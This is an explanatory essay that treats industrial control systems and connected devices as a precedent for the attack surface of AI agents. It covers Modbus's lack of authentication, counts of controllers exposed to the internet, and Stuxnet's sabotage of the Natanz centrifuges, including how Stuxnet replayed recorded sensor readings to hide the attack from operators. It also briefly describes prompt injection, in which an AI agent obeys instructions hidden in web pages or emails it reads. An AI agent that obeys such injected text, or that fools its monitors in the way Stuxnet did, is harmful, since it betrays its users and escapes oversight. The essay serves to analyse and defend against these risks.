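# Connected devices and industrial control systems as a precedent for AI's attack surface

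## Control systems, connected devices and the meaning of "attack surface"

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the controllers, sensors, networks and operator screens that run an industrial process, such as a water plant, a power station or a bottling line. These systems were once isolated from other computers. Over about forty years, their owners connected them first to company offices and later to the internet, because a network link costs less than sending a technician. Manufacturers also connected household devices such as cameras and routers. Security lagged behind in both cases, and attackers have wrecked centrifuges in an Iranian uranium plant, cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine and used hijacked cameras to knock websites offline. The damage has still been much smaller than one would expect from the number of machines attackers can reach.

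Companies are now connecting artificial intelligence to email accounts, payment systems, software and machinery. Many of the products are AI agents, meaning AI models that take actions through tools, accounts or devices rather than only producing text. The history of connecting machines before securing them can serve as a warning about connecting AI to everything, which would give a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend), or a person using AI, many more ways to do harm. It can also serve as reassurance, since so much exposure led to comparatively little damage. Choosing between these readings takes some knowledge of what a control system does and what changes when someone connects it.

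### A water pump and its controller

In a town's water tower, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that switches pumps, valves, motors or breakers. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level that engineers have chosen, say five meters. If the water is lower, the PLC starts the pump that fills the tower, and when the water reaches five meters, it stops the pump. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a control loop and gives a range of milliseconds to minutes for one cycle.

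Staff use an operator screen to see the level and change the set point. A utility with thirty pumps spread over a county can avoid having a person at each screen by using SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that lets operators watch and command equipment at many sites. SCADA gathers readings over radio, telephone lines or other links and sends commands back. In one layout that NIST describes, the control center requests data from each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. The PLC at each site still runs its own loop, so a broken link need not stop the pump.

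An intruder could interfere with this arrangement in several places. Raising the set point could make the tank overflow. A false reading on the operator's screen could lead the operator to cause the damage, and a blocked link could stop the control room from monitoring the tank. Safeguards other than computer security often prevent such damage. A safety system forces a process into a safe state when it crosses a limit. A simple example is a float switch that cuts the motor when the tank is full. Staff may also have a manual fallback, the ability to run the process by hand when the automation fails or someone cuts it off. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems behind an air gap, with no network connection to anything else, though NIST notes that some modern designs let the safety system and the control system communicate.

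Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. It includes industrial control systems, building heating and electronic door locks. Information technology (IT) handles data. The two increasingly use the same computers and network protocols, but owners replace and update OT more slowly. A typical IT component lasts three to five years, while an OT component often lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. An office can install a security update and restart its machines overnight, but at a plant the vendor and the owner both have to test the update first, and the owner may have to schedule the shutdown days or weeks ahead. Some OT runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue updates, and older controllers may lack the memory for encryption or even password protection.

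This caution is needed because OT puts human safety first, followed by keeping the process running, whereas the main worry in IT is usually that someone will steal or alter data. NIST rules out any OT security measure that impairs safety. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible on an office laptop, but in a plant it could lock out an operator who needs to stop a tank from overflowing.

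The Internet of Things (IoT) means everyday devices with network connections, such as cameras, routers, video recorders and television boxes. Many ship with default credentials, a user name and password that are often the same on every unit, and many owners never change them. An attacker who knows these credentials can log in to thousands of devices and control them together as a botnet. One common use is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which overloads a target with traffic from many sources at once. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) point out in *When will my PLC support Mirai?* that a botnet is a parasite, so it needs devices with enough spare computing power to keep working normally. The owner of a hijacked camera may never notice, because the attack harms the target of the traffic, whereas an attack on the water pump harms the town.

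### What counts as attack surface

"Attack surface" is a common but loosely defined phrase in computer security. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed 644 works that used the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. They trace its use in security to a 2003 magazine article by Michael Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft.

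Later work made the idea precise. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, also from 2003, wanted to know whether a new version of a system was more secure than the old one. Counting bugs was no good, they argued, because the count leaves out the bugs nobody has found and treats a trivial flaw like a disastrous one. They counted opportunities for attack instead, along three dimensions:

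- targets and enablers, meaning the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or can use along the way
- the channels and protocols through which the attacker reaches them
- the access rights attached to them.

Howard and colleagues' worked example scores versions of Windows on twenty features. An open network socket counts 1.0. A background service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator's rights, so the same program can add from 0.4 to 2.1 depending on its configuration. The score does not count bugs. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server installed scored 598.3 by default and 395.4 after the researchers applied Microsoft's own security checklist. Machines locked down with that checklist escaped the Code Red worm, which is some evidence that the score measures something real, though the researchers offer it only as a consistency check.

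Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing refined the definition in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). For them the attack surface is the set of resources that an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out of it. These resources are the system's entry and exit points (the routines that receive or send data), its channels, and the data items, such as files, that outsiders can also read or write. A resource contributes more if an attacker could do more damage with it, and less if using it takes more effort:

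contribution of a resource = damage potential ÷ effort

Adding up the contributions gives three totals, one for each kind of resource. On the water pump, the routine that accepts a new set point is an entry point, the radio link is a channel, and the configuration file that the PLC loads is a data item. If the PLC accepts a set point from anyone, an attacker needs almost no effort to send one, and the ratio of potential damage to effort is large. A web page that shows the water level to anyone takes just as little effort to reach, but an attacker can do much less with it.

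NIST's online glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter the system, cause an effect on it or extract data from it.

The boundary of the attack surface is harder to draw for AI agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the web pages, emails and PDFs that an agent retrieves as entry points because of prompt injection, in which an AI follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. Agents also often hold access tokens for mail, payment and cloud services. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, almost everything the agent reads is a data item that outsiders can write, and each token raises the damage potential.

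*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) tries to measure the attack surface of one such agent. For each interface, it multiplies the measured chance of a successful attack, the importance of what the attacker reaches, the extra privilege gained and how long the opening lasts, then adds up the results. This is closer to a measure of risk than of attack surface, since the result depends on how capable the attacker is. Howard and colleagues had deliberately avoided assigning probabilities to attacks. Unlike a plain count, the newer measure accounts for cases where a small increase in what the agent can do opens several dependent routes of attack at once, so that the total grows more than proportionally.

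In 2003, Howard and colleagues warned that it would be a big mistake to compare the attack surface scores of Windows and Linux, because the two systems have different features and face different threats. A PLC and an AI agent have far less in common than two operating systems do, so comparing the sizes of their attack surfaces cannot settle whether one is a precedent for the other. The industrial record can show what happened to one kind of system as its owners connected it, and whether the reasons also apply to AI.

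### Reach, weakness, skill and harm

People often say "attack surface" when they mean something narrower. A system is exposed if it can be reached from the public internet, whether or not it has a known flaw. A vulnerability, in the wording that Howard and colleagues adopt, is an error or weakness in design, implementation or operation. Attacker skill describes the attacker rather than the system, and the consequence is the result of a successful attack.

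Two pump controllers show why the distinctions between a bug, exposure and an attack surface matter. One is exposed because it is on the public internet, though its software has no bugs. The other has a well-known flaw but isn't exposed, because it is in a locked room with no network connection. Both have an attack surface, since a stranger can try the first controller's network port and somebody with the key to the door can reach the second's maintenance socket.

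The first controller may be quite safe if "no bugs" means that it properly checks who is sending it commands. Many real controllers don't check. Dodson and colleagues explain that the older industrial protocols have no authentication, so a remote attacker can take control of a device by sending it correctly formed commands. Engineers call such equipment insecure by design. It carries out any command it receives because its designers assumed a trusted network, so a stranger can stop the pump even when the controller matches its specification perfectly.

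This case also exposes a gap in the formal definition of 2003, in which Howard and colleagues model a vulnerability as the difference between a system's actual and intended behavior. By that definition the controller has no vulnerability, because its designers intended it to stop the pump on command. The looser wording includes weakness in design, so it covers this case and is the one to use for OT.

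The ranking also depends on who is attacking. The flawed controller in the locked room is easily the safer of the two against someone idly scanning the internet, but it may be the easier target for a maintenance contractor with a grudge.

A simple product keeps these considerations apart:

expected harm = N × w × k × h

Here N is the number of systems an attacker can reach, and w is the share of them that are weak because of a bug, a default password or a design that accepts commands from anyone. The factor k is the chance that an intruder can turn access into damage, which depends on the intruder's skill and on whether float switches and manual fallbacks prevent it. The harm per successful attack is h. The product doesn't include the likelihood that anyone attacks, so it is best read as the harm to expect if somebody tries.

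Connecting machines raises N but does not automatically raise the other three factors. The argument that AI is dangerous because companies are building it into everything is, as it stands, only about N. Dodson and colleagues, for example, followed industrial controllers that were reachable and mostly unpatched, yet in 2020 they judged the actual risk to be low. They had run 120 decoy controllers and searched 70 million posts on hacker forums, and had found little competence or interest in industrial systems. That evidence concerns large-scale cybercrime and is much less informative about a state targeting one particular plant.

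Formulas of this kind have known defects. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) examined a similar formula that US planners used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorism. One of Cox's objections is that the formula ignores correlations among its factors. Suppose an attacker can reach two plants, only one of which is weak, and any intruder who gets into the weak one will succeed. One plant could cause 100 units of harm and the other none, so the average is 50. Multiplying the number of plants, the share that are weak, the chance of success and the average harm gives 2 × ½ × 1 × 50 = 50. The true figure is 100 if the weak plant is the dangerous one and zero if the weak plant is the harmless one. In practice, the correlation between weakness and potential harm could be negative or positive. Small utilities may have the worst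 security and the fewest customers, while a large old plant may have obsolete controllers and the potential to cause great harm.

Risks also do not simply add up. A hundred thousand hijacked cameras can take down a large website that one camera could barely affect, so in a DDoS attack h depends on N. Similarly, a town whose pumps fail can borrow crews and spare parts from neighboring towns, unless their pumps failed the same morning. Failures in power grids can also cascade physically. In an example NIST sketches, a microwave link fails, operators lose monitoring and control, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that reaches water treatment and pipelines. Multiplying the average harm of one isolated failure by the number of failures would miss most of these effects.

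Attackers adapt, too. According to Dodson and colleagues, most cybercriminals reuse tools from more skilled people rather than finding flaws themselves, so the release of one good tool can quickly raise k for many attackers. Cox recommends choosing a defense based on the attacker's best response to each option. For example, a utility that takes its pumps off the internet lowers N, but an attacker who still wants to get in will look for another route, such as a contractor's laptop.

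## How industrial controllers came to be reachable from the internet

The first industrial controllers had no network that an attacker could use. Wires ran from each sensor to the controller and from the controller to each motor, so anyone who wanted to interfere had to be in the building. Owners gave up that protection in several steps, each of which saved money or labor but invalidated an assumption the designers had made about who could send the equipment a command.

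### From a shared cable to the cellular modem

In 1979 Modicon, a maker of PLCs, published Modbus, a set of rules for messages between its controllers and other equipment over a serial line, which sends data one bit at a time. One cable could now serve many devices, which saved wiring. A Modbus message contains the number of the receiving device, a code for the action (read this value, write that one), some data, and a checksum that catches errors from electrical noise. Nothing in it proves who sent it. According to the automation company Beckhoff's *Modbus* page, the protocol was designed mainly to be easy to set up and maintain, and the original has no encryption or authentication. This was reasonable at the time, because the sender was almost certainly someone connected to the line inside the plant.

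Engineers soon used Modbus beyond a single building. Its relaxed timing made it usable over telephone modems, according to *Modbus The Manual*, so an engineer could check a distant pump station without driving there. But unless the owner had protected the modem separately, anyone who knew the phone number could reach the controller without entering the site.

Ethernet, the standard for office networks, came next. Schneider Electric, which had acquired Modicon, began promoting it for factories in 1996, according to Automation World's *Modbus Provides Simple, Low-Cost Ethernet Communication* (2003). Plants could then use the same cheap cables and switches as offices. Modbus itself barely changed. Control Global's *Introduction to Modbus* describes the new version as the old protocol in a wrapper of TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic. The wrapper helps a message reach its destination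 but still doesn't prove who sent it. Operators could assume that any device on a serial cable belonged there, but an Ethernet switch accepts any laptop, and TCP/IP can carry messages in from any connected network. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1* (2004) mentions as a selling point that "the Internet community" can reach Modbus devices at a reserved port.

Owners of older equipment could avoid the price of a new controller by buying a converter, a small box with a serial socket on one side and a network socket on the other. Umbelino (2026) notes in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a study for the security ratings company Bitsight, that these converters often ship with default credentials or no authentication. Anyone who can reach the converter can then send commands to a controller that was designed to receive them only over a cable in the same room.

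Once the plant and the office used the same kind of network, joining them was cheap, and managers could see how much water had gone out and which machines were idle without anyone copying readings by hand. *Time-to-Lie* (2024), a study of decoy controllers, attributes the merging of these once separate systems to wide-area networks and the demand for data, and points out that it opened routes of attack that the devices' designers had never considered. Everyone on a plant-only network had worked on the process, but after the merger an attacker could get in through an infected email attachment in the accounts department and from there try to reach a pump.

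Vendors also wanted remote access. *From Exposed to Exploited* (Wu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2021) attributes the rapid rise in internet-facing controllers to demand for remote control, one benefit of which is easier maintenance. A vendor who can log in remotely may diagnose a fault within the hour, and the utility doesn't pay for travel. But the utility then depends on the vendor's staff, laptops and passwords, over which it has little control. Its own checks on remote access can also be informal. *AI has ended the assumption* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article about a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, describes plants where staff often approve after-hours access by phone or radio because they recognize the caller's voice. One in five survey respondents had encountered deepfake-assisted attempts to deceive site staff.

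The last step was to connect controllers over cellular links, without a plant network. Wells, pump houses and substations are often unstaffed, and *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that a cellular link may be the best or only option at such sites. It saves operators from laying cable and visiting the site. If the mobile carrier gives the modem a public internet address and the modem passes traffic on to the controller, anyone on the internet can send that controller a message. The assumption that a plant has a network boundary that someone can guard then no longer holds. According to the security company Forescout (2026), the July 2026 attacks on Minnesota water utilities affected two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations in the city of Plymouth, all on cellular links.

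### The Purdue model and its shortcuts

Engineers did have a plan for keeping the office away from the pump. The Purdue model, which a group led by Theodore Williams at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s, sorts a plant's computers into levels according to how close they are to the physical process. It began as a description of how information should flow through a factory, and security engineers later used it to decide where to put barriers. In a water utility the levels are roughly these:

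- Level 0: the sensors, pumps and valves
- Level 1: the PLCs
- Level 2: the operator screens and SCADA software
- Level 3: systems for the whole site, such as the database of past readings
- Levels 4 and 5: the office network and the wider organization, which connects to the internet

Traffic should pass only between neighboring levels, through firewalls that permit a short list of connections. Many plants add a buffer zone between levels 3 and 4 that holds a copy of the data the office uses, so office computers never contact the control network. An intruder who starts in the office must then cross several barriers, which does seem to help. In its lessons from recent incidents, the SANS Institute (2026) reports that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in flat networks, which have no internal barriers, and that similar intrusions into well-divided networks were slower and easier to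 notice.

The model doesn't add access control to the PLC itself, though. Level 1 can do without passwords only as long as the levels above it keep strangers out, and a remote connection to a lower level bypasses them. A cellular modem wired to a PLC connects level 1 directly to the internet. A vendor's login may arrive at level 2 or 3, behind the main firewall. Some newer controllers can bypass levels without extra hardware because, as Umbelino describes, they have built-in web servers or can push data directly to a cloud platform. AI can add another way around the levels. In the SANS survey that Help Net Security covers, 26% of the AI deployments in industrial operations could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents weren't sure about another 26%.

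### Why a patch does not cure "insecure by design"

Peterson (2025), in *OT is the Venice of security infrastructure*, estimates that over 90% of the protocols for communicating with PLCs and similar devices are insecure by design, meaning they were deliberately designed without any cryptographic check on who sent a message or whether someone altered it. Peterson adds that an intruder can manipulate the process only as far as the controller's own inputs and outputs allow, so someone who takes over the pump's PLC can't change the chlorine dose unless that PLC also runs the dosing equipment. But Peterson considers it trivial to disable the controller altogether.

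The controllers' software has weaknesses as well as their protocols. In *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) analyzed the software of 45 product families from ten major vendors and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every family, 53 in total. None of the systems they examined used digital signatures for control logic, the program that tells a PLC when to start a pump, for example. A controller therefore can't verify whether a program came from its owner or an intruder. 78% had no signatures for firmware either, and only about half required any authentication before accepting new firmware. A physical switch that blocks reprogramming during normal operation would help, but only 17% of devices had separate modes for running and programming. Yet 74% of the products held a security certification. The sample isn't random,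 but it does describe equipment that plants use, since the researchers chose products that were common among the customers of Forescout, where two of them worked.

A patch repairs software that does something its designers didn't intend. Suppose the pump's PLC crashes when it receives an overlong message. The vendor issues an update, the owner installs it, and the PLC no longer crashes. But it will still stop the pump when a stranger sends a correct stop command, because operators need that feature. The vendor could make the PLC require proof of identity, but then every operator screen and engineering laptop that communicates with it would have to supply that proof.

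Forescout makes the same point about controllers from Rockwell Automation, a large American maker. Updates can fix particular flaws, but they don't make it acceptable to put a controller on the public internet, and the port for engineering commands remains a significant risk even when the software has no exploitable bug. The MicroLogix 1100, one of the models that attackers targeted in 2026, will probably get no more updates, because Rockwell discontinued it in 2022.

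Fixing this properly requires a different protocol. Umbelino reviews 15 industrial protocols and interfaces and finds that nearly all have a secure variant, but few plants use it. The secure version of BACnet, the main protocol for heating and lighting in large buildings, needs new routers and somebody to manage digital certificates. The secure version of EtherNet/IP, which Rockwell's controllers use, needs hardware that supports it. Industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, so replacement is slow even where owners want it.

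Old hardware can't be the whole explanation. Peterson reports vendors as saying that only a tiny percentage of new projects choose the secure versions, and a new project has no old controllers to accommodate. He compares OT security to Venice, where fine buildings stand on a weak foundation and are safe as long as the water stays out. For most plants, then, keeping strangers off the network is the main practical defense, so the number of controllers strangers can already reach matters a good deal.

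### Search engines for machines

For a while, exposed controllers were protected because nobody was likely to find them by chance among some four billion internet addresses. That protection began to end in 2009 with Shodan, a search engine that lists devices rather than web pages. Censys followed in 2015 as a research project and later became a company.

Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe in *Censys* how their engine sends short probes to internet addresses around the clock, about 26.5 million a second. Each probe tests one port, a numbered entrance to a machine. When something answers, the engine identifies the protocol and completes its opening exchange. It can do this for about 200 protocols, including several industrial ones. From the replies it derives details such as the manufacturer and software version, and stores them in a searchable record. Someone looking for a particular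 model of controller can search these records instead of scanning the internet themselves.

Search engines for internet-connected devices are quite good at recognizing industrial equipment, or at least what looks like it. *ICSLure* (2025) reports that when a simulated wind farm was put online as a decoy, both Shodan and Censys found its controller and classified it as an industrial component. Durumeric and colleagues acknowledge that attackers use the engines too, and say that Censys now adjusts what each user can see to limit abuse.

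In the 2026 SANS survey, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial way in for attackers, up from 33% the year before, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. According to Help Net Security, the survey's author, Michael Hoffman, writes that AI-enabled scanning has ended the assumption that an obscure device is safe. Shodan had already undermined that assumption some seventeen years earlier, though AI may well have made the search faster.

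### Counting exposed controllers

Defenders use the same tools to count industrial devices exposed to the internet. Censys (2026) and Bitsight publish totals from their own scans, and SC Media's *Internet exposed ICS prevalence declines* reports earlier Bitsight results. Using figures from several search engines, the SANS Internet Storm Center reported that the number of industrial control systems on the internet was lower (Kopriva, 2021), and later that the number of accessible industrial devices appeared to have risen (Kopriva, 2024). Forescout used Shodan to track only Rockwell controllers.

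| Source | What it counts | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight, via SC Media | exposed industrial control systems | nearly 140,000 (2019) | under 100,000 (June 2023) |
| Kopriva, using Shodan | addresses with an industrial device | 80,800 (May 2021) | 111,100 (April 2024) |
| Censys | hosts running industrial services | about 129,000 (2024) | about 134,000 (early 2026) |
| Forescout, using Shodan | Rockwell controllers | 7,814 (March 2020) | 4,169 (June 2026) |

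Bitsight's newest figure is higher than any of these, at about 180,000 for 2025. The counts differ so much partly because there is no agreed definition of an industrial device. In April 2024, Kopriva got 61,700 from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet, and 237,200 from Censys. The Censys label included devices that used none of the common industrial protocols, and the figure fell to 106,200 when Kopriva excluded them. The counts differ even for a single protocol. Censys listed 54,770 Modbus devices, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver about 6,300. A report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory gave a much higher count of 19.6 million "devices and services" in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). These were spread across 1.77 million addresses, or about eleven per address.

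The counts also depend on the unit. A controller that answers on both a Modbus port and a web port is one host with two services. Censys (2024) reported more than 145,000 exposed industrial *services*, and comparing that figure with the 134,000 *hosts* of 2026 shows a decline that may not exist. Censys also revised its host count in August 2026, removing hosts that it decided were probably not real industrial devices. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026) still gives the preliminary figure of about 138,000. The correction of 4,000 is nearly as large as the 5,000 increase that Censys reports since 2024.

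Bitsight counts the unique addresses it sees in a month. Many industrial devices change addresses often, so a modem that gets a new one every week could be counted four times. Umbelino avoids yearly totals for this reason, but monthly totals can also overcount, to a lesser degree. This probably explains part of the gap between Bitsight's and Censys's counts, though their protocol lists also differ.

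Other errors push in both directions:

- Decoys inflate the count. Censys labeled 307 of the 106,200 devices in Kopriva's narrower search as decoys, and Kopriva thinks the real number is significantly higher.
- Old records inflate it too. When Durumeric and colleagues checked whether listed services of all kinds were still online, 92% of Censys's were, 68% of Shodan's and 10% of those from a third engine, ZoomEye. They were testing their own product against its competitors.
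- Searches that rely on port numbers can miss a controller on an unusual port or mistake something else for one, as *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) explains. WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Cyber Resilience*, a notice from a security information service for water utilities, cites research suggesting that the true number is much larger than previously thought.

A controller can be reachable from the internet without being operated over it. *Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis* (2020) examined traffic passing through an internet exchange, where networks hand data to each other, and found that the industrial hosts listed by Shodan rarely used industrial protocols there. Many owners may therefore not need the exposure.

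So the total is uncertain by a factor of two or so, and perhaps more. A single series with a constant method is better evidence about the trend, and these series don't support the common claim that exposure only ever grows. Kopriva found significantly fewer devices in May 2021 than a year earlier. The number on Shodan then rose sharply and hovered around 100,000. Bitsight's count was lower in 2023 than in 2019, so two respectable sources disagree about the direction of change in the early 2020s. In September 2025 Umbelino, in *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting*, warned that exposure might reach 200,000 within a year. On the same 13 protocols, it peaked in January 2025 and stayed around 170,000 for the rest of the year. (The figure of 180,000 for 2025 comes from adding two more protocols.)

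Exposed Rockwell controllers show the clearest fall, 47% in six years, though Forescout found 4,407 on August 3, 2026, slightly more than in June. Censys's *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) tracked four other product lines that Iranian hackers had attacked or shown interest in. Exposure of all four fell between June 2025 and March 2026, by 2.8% to 30.9%. The largest, the Niagara building-control system, went from about 43,000 exposed systems to over 62,000 in September and then back to about 40,000, and Censys doesn't know why. That temporary increase was nearly four times the entire rise in Censys's global count since 2024, so "roughly flat" is a safer description of the global count than "up 4%".

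A flat total can hide regional changes. Kopriva saw the number of exposed devices fall in the United States between 2021 and 2024 while it rose worldwide, and Europe's share has shrunk since 2024. More than 80% of exposed industrial hosts also run an ordinary IT service, such as a web server or a remote login, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026), so an intruder may not need to understand the industrial protocol. Umbelino finds such services slowly becoming more common on industrial equipment, which means the attack surface of each exposed device can grow even if the number of exposed devices doesn't.

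### Why nobody can warn the owners

Researchers who find an exposed controller and want to tell its owner start with the public register of internet addresses, which names the organization that holds each address. If a factory has its own block of addresses, the register names the factory. But about 70% of exposed industrial hosts, or some 94,000, are on consumer and mobile networks, where the register usually names the telephone or internet company instead. Help Net Security reports that Verizon's cellular network alone has 10% of the world's exposed industrial hosts and 27.5% of the exposed operator screens.

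The carrier is a poor substitute for the owner because, as Censys points out, it doesn't operate the device and has no authority over its settings. The carrier presumably knows who pays for the connection, but that may be a contractor who installed the modem years ago. The utility may not know the modem exists. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in July 2026 that modems installed by operators, vendors or contractors may be missing from the utility's records and routine scans.

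Researchers can look for clues to a device's owner in the data it exposes, but these are seldom conclusive. In Eagan, Minnesota, Forescout found 15 controllers with neighboring network addresses, similar serial numbers and identical GPS coordinates. The city's water utility has 20 wells and six reservoirs or towers, which is consistent with 15 controllers, but nothing in the data confirmed that they belonged to the utility. An attacker doesn't need to know who owns a pump to send a command that stops it.

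Umbelino wants internet providers to watch for industrial protocols on their networks and warn their customers, which would get around the gap in the register. Forescout recommends moving cellular modems to a private network within the carrier that can't be reached from the public internet. This would protect even a controller that accepts every command, but someone who knows about the modem has to arrange the move.

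## Stuxnet and the limits of isolation

If the controller of the town's water pump were air-gapped, it would have no connection to outside networks through a cellular modem, a vendor login or a cable to the office. Shodan could not list it, and a stranger on another continent could not send it a stop command. The air gap would protect the pump from anyone whose only means of attack is a network.

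But an engineer still has to plug in a laptop to change the controller's program, and someone may copy its readings onto a USB stick to take to the office. The attackers behind Stuxnet relied on connections like these. Stuxnet was malware (malicious software) built to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, between about 2007 and 2010. The United States and Israel created it, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026).

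### How Stuxnet got in

The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*). But the controllers had no screens or keyboards, so engineers wrote the control programs on a separate computer, typically a Windows laptop with the manufacturer's software, and then transferred them. Anyone who infected that computer could reach the controller the next time an engineer connected the two for routine work.

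The most detailed account of the attack is Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), which combines an analysis of the code with photographs and television footage of the plant. The first known version of Stuxnet could not spread by itself, so someone had to install it on an engineering computer or bring it in on a USB stick, inside an infected configuration file. Zetter reports that a Dutch mole installed it in the fall of 2007.

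The 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. It used Windows flaws that Microsoft hadn't yet patched, and later copies carried stolen digital certificates that made them look like legitimate software. Langner infers that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who worked on the controllers, or had never had direct access to the equipment they now wanted to attack.

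In its 2011 dossier on Stuxnet, the security company Symantec traced the infections it could reconstruct to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected some of them repeatedly between June 2009 and May 2010. At one, the same infected USB stick was plugged into three computers. Langner believes that contractors then carried the malware into Natanz and connected their equipment to its most critical systems without objection from the guards. Symantec gives a similar account but labels it speculation, and Albright and colleagues suggest that the plant's staff may have carried the malware in. In all three accounts, it reached the plant through someone who had permission to be there.

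### The pressure attack

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate lighter uranium from heavier. At Natanz, pipes joined 164 centrifuges into a cascade with 15 stages. The centrifuges were IR-1s, an obsolete design that broke often. Iran could build new ones faster than the old ones broke, so it tolerated the losses and used a protection system to keep the rest of the cascade running when centrifuges failed.

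When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbors. If that happened to several centrifuges in one stage, the gas pressure there rose. Extra pressure puts stress on the rotor, the spinning tube inside the centrifuge, so an exhaust valve opened to let some gas out.

The first version of Stuxnet infected the controllers that ran this protection system. Each controller handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The malicious code sat between the controller's legitimate program and the sensors and valves, and normally passed everything through unchanged. When a rare combination of process conditions occurred, it attacked:

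1. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, both to the legitimate program and to the operators' screens.
2. It closed valves at both ends of the cascade, so that gas kept flowing in but could not flow out.
3. It kept the exhaust valves shut. Small separate controllers opened these valves when they measured too much pressure, and Langner thinks Stuxnet changed their calibration so that every pressure looked normal to them.
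4. It monitored the centrifuges and stopped before the pressure destroyed them all.

The readings showed a healthy cascade to the operators and to any alarm software that used them. The legitimate program went on issuing commands, but they no longer reached the valves. The attackers were able to use a protection system to do damage because its limits were settings that another computer could change, whereas a float switch wired directly to a pump's motor has no such setting.

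Langner concludes that the attackers deliberately held back. High enough pressure would have turned the gas solid and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Raising the pressure for a while and then stopping would make rotors wear out early, in a plant where staff already expected rotors to break.

### The speed attack

The 2009 version still contained the pressure attack but no longer ran it. It targeted different controllers, which set the speed of the centrifuge motors, and it acted about once a month. One run commanded the rotors to speed up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. The next commanded them to slow to 120 revolutions per minute and then return to normal speed, which took fifty minutes in all. The IR-1 normally runs faster than certain critical speeds at which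 its rotor vibrates. Each slowdown and restart takes the rotor through those speeds, and the vibration can break the rotor.

The rotors may not have reached the speeds the code set. Albright and colleagues calculate that at the top speed the rotor wall would move at 443 meters per second, about the most its aluminum can withstand. But they think the fifteen-minute speedup may have been too short to reach that speed, and that the slowdown may have ended before the rotors lost a fifth of their speed.

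Langner, who helped to uncover Stuxnet's replay of recorded readings, says it happened only during the pressure attack, though many accounts place it in the speed attack. Stuxnet hid the speed attack more crudely, by suspending the controller's legitimate program for up to an hour. That program also updated the speed values in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the old ones. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a frozen number looked right. Langner adds that experienced staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall.

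### What the attackers had to know

Stuxnet's developers had to know which valves to close, how the stages were arranged, which sensors would raise an alarm and how much stress a rotor could take. They couldn't have learned this just by studying the plant's computers. The 2009 code checked for two particular makes of frequency converter, the device that sets a motor's speed. Albright and colleagues found that even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected Natanz regularly, didn't know which makes the plant used.

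Langner argues that the attackers must also have tested the code on a working cascade filled with uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in pressure and speed. Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* reports a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006, after which President Bush authorized the operation. Symantec estimates that the later version of Stuxnet alone took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner guesses that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, an expense that attackers who don't mind being noticed could avoid.

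The pressure attack was fragile because it was so closely tailored. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade, and Langner says this alone would have made the attack useless.

### A hundred thousand infected computers

By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran, and infected internet addresses in more than 155 countries. It did this by monitoring traffic to the servers that Stuxnet contacted, so the figure leaves out any computer that could not connect to them, probably including the engineering laptops that mattered most.

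Stuxnet spread between computers that shared a local network or a USB stick, and did not search the internet for random victims. It could still reach distant computers because contractors who worked at Natanz had other customers, and those customers had other contractors, some of whom logged in remotely from far away. Symantec also attributes the spread beyond the first victims to organizations that worked together. About 12,000 of the infections, on 1,800 different computer domains, trace back to ten initial ones. Langner says it is impossible that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, as a popular story has it, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that spread.

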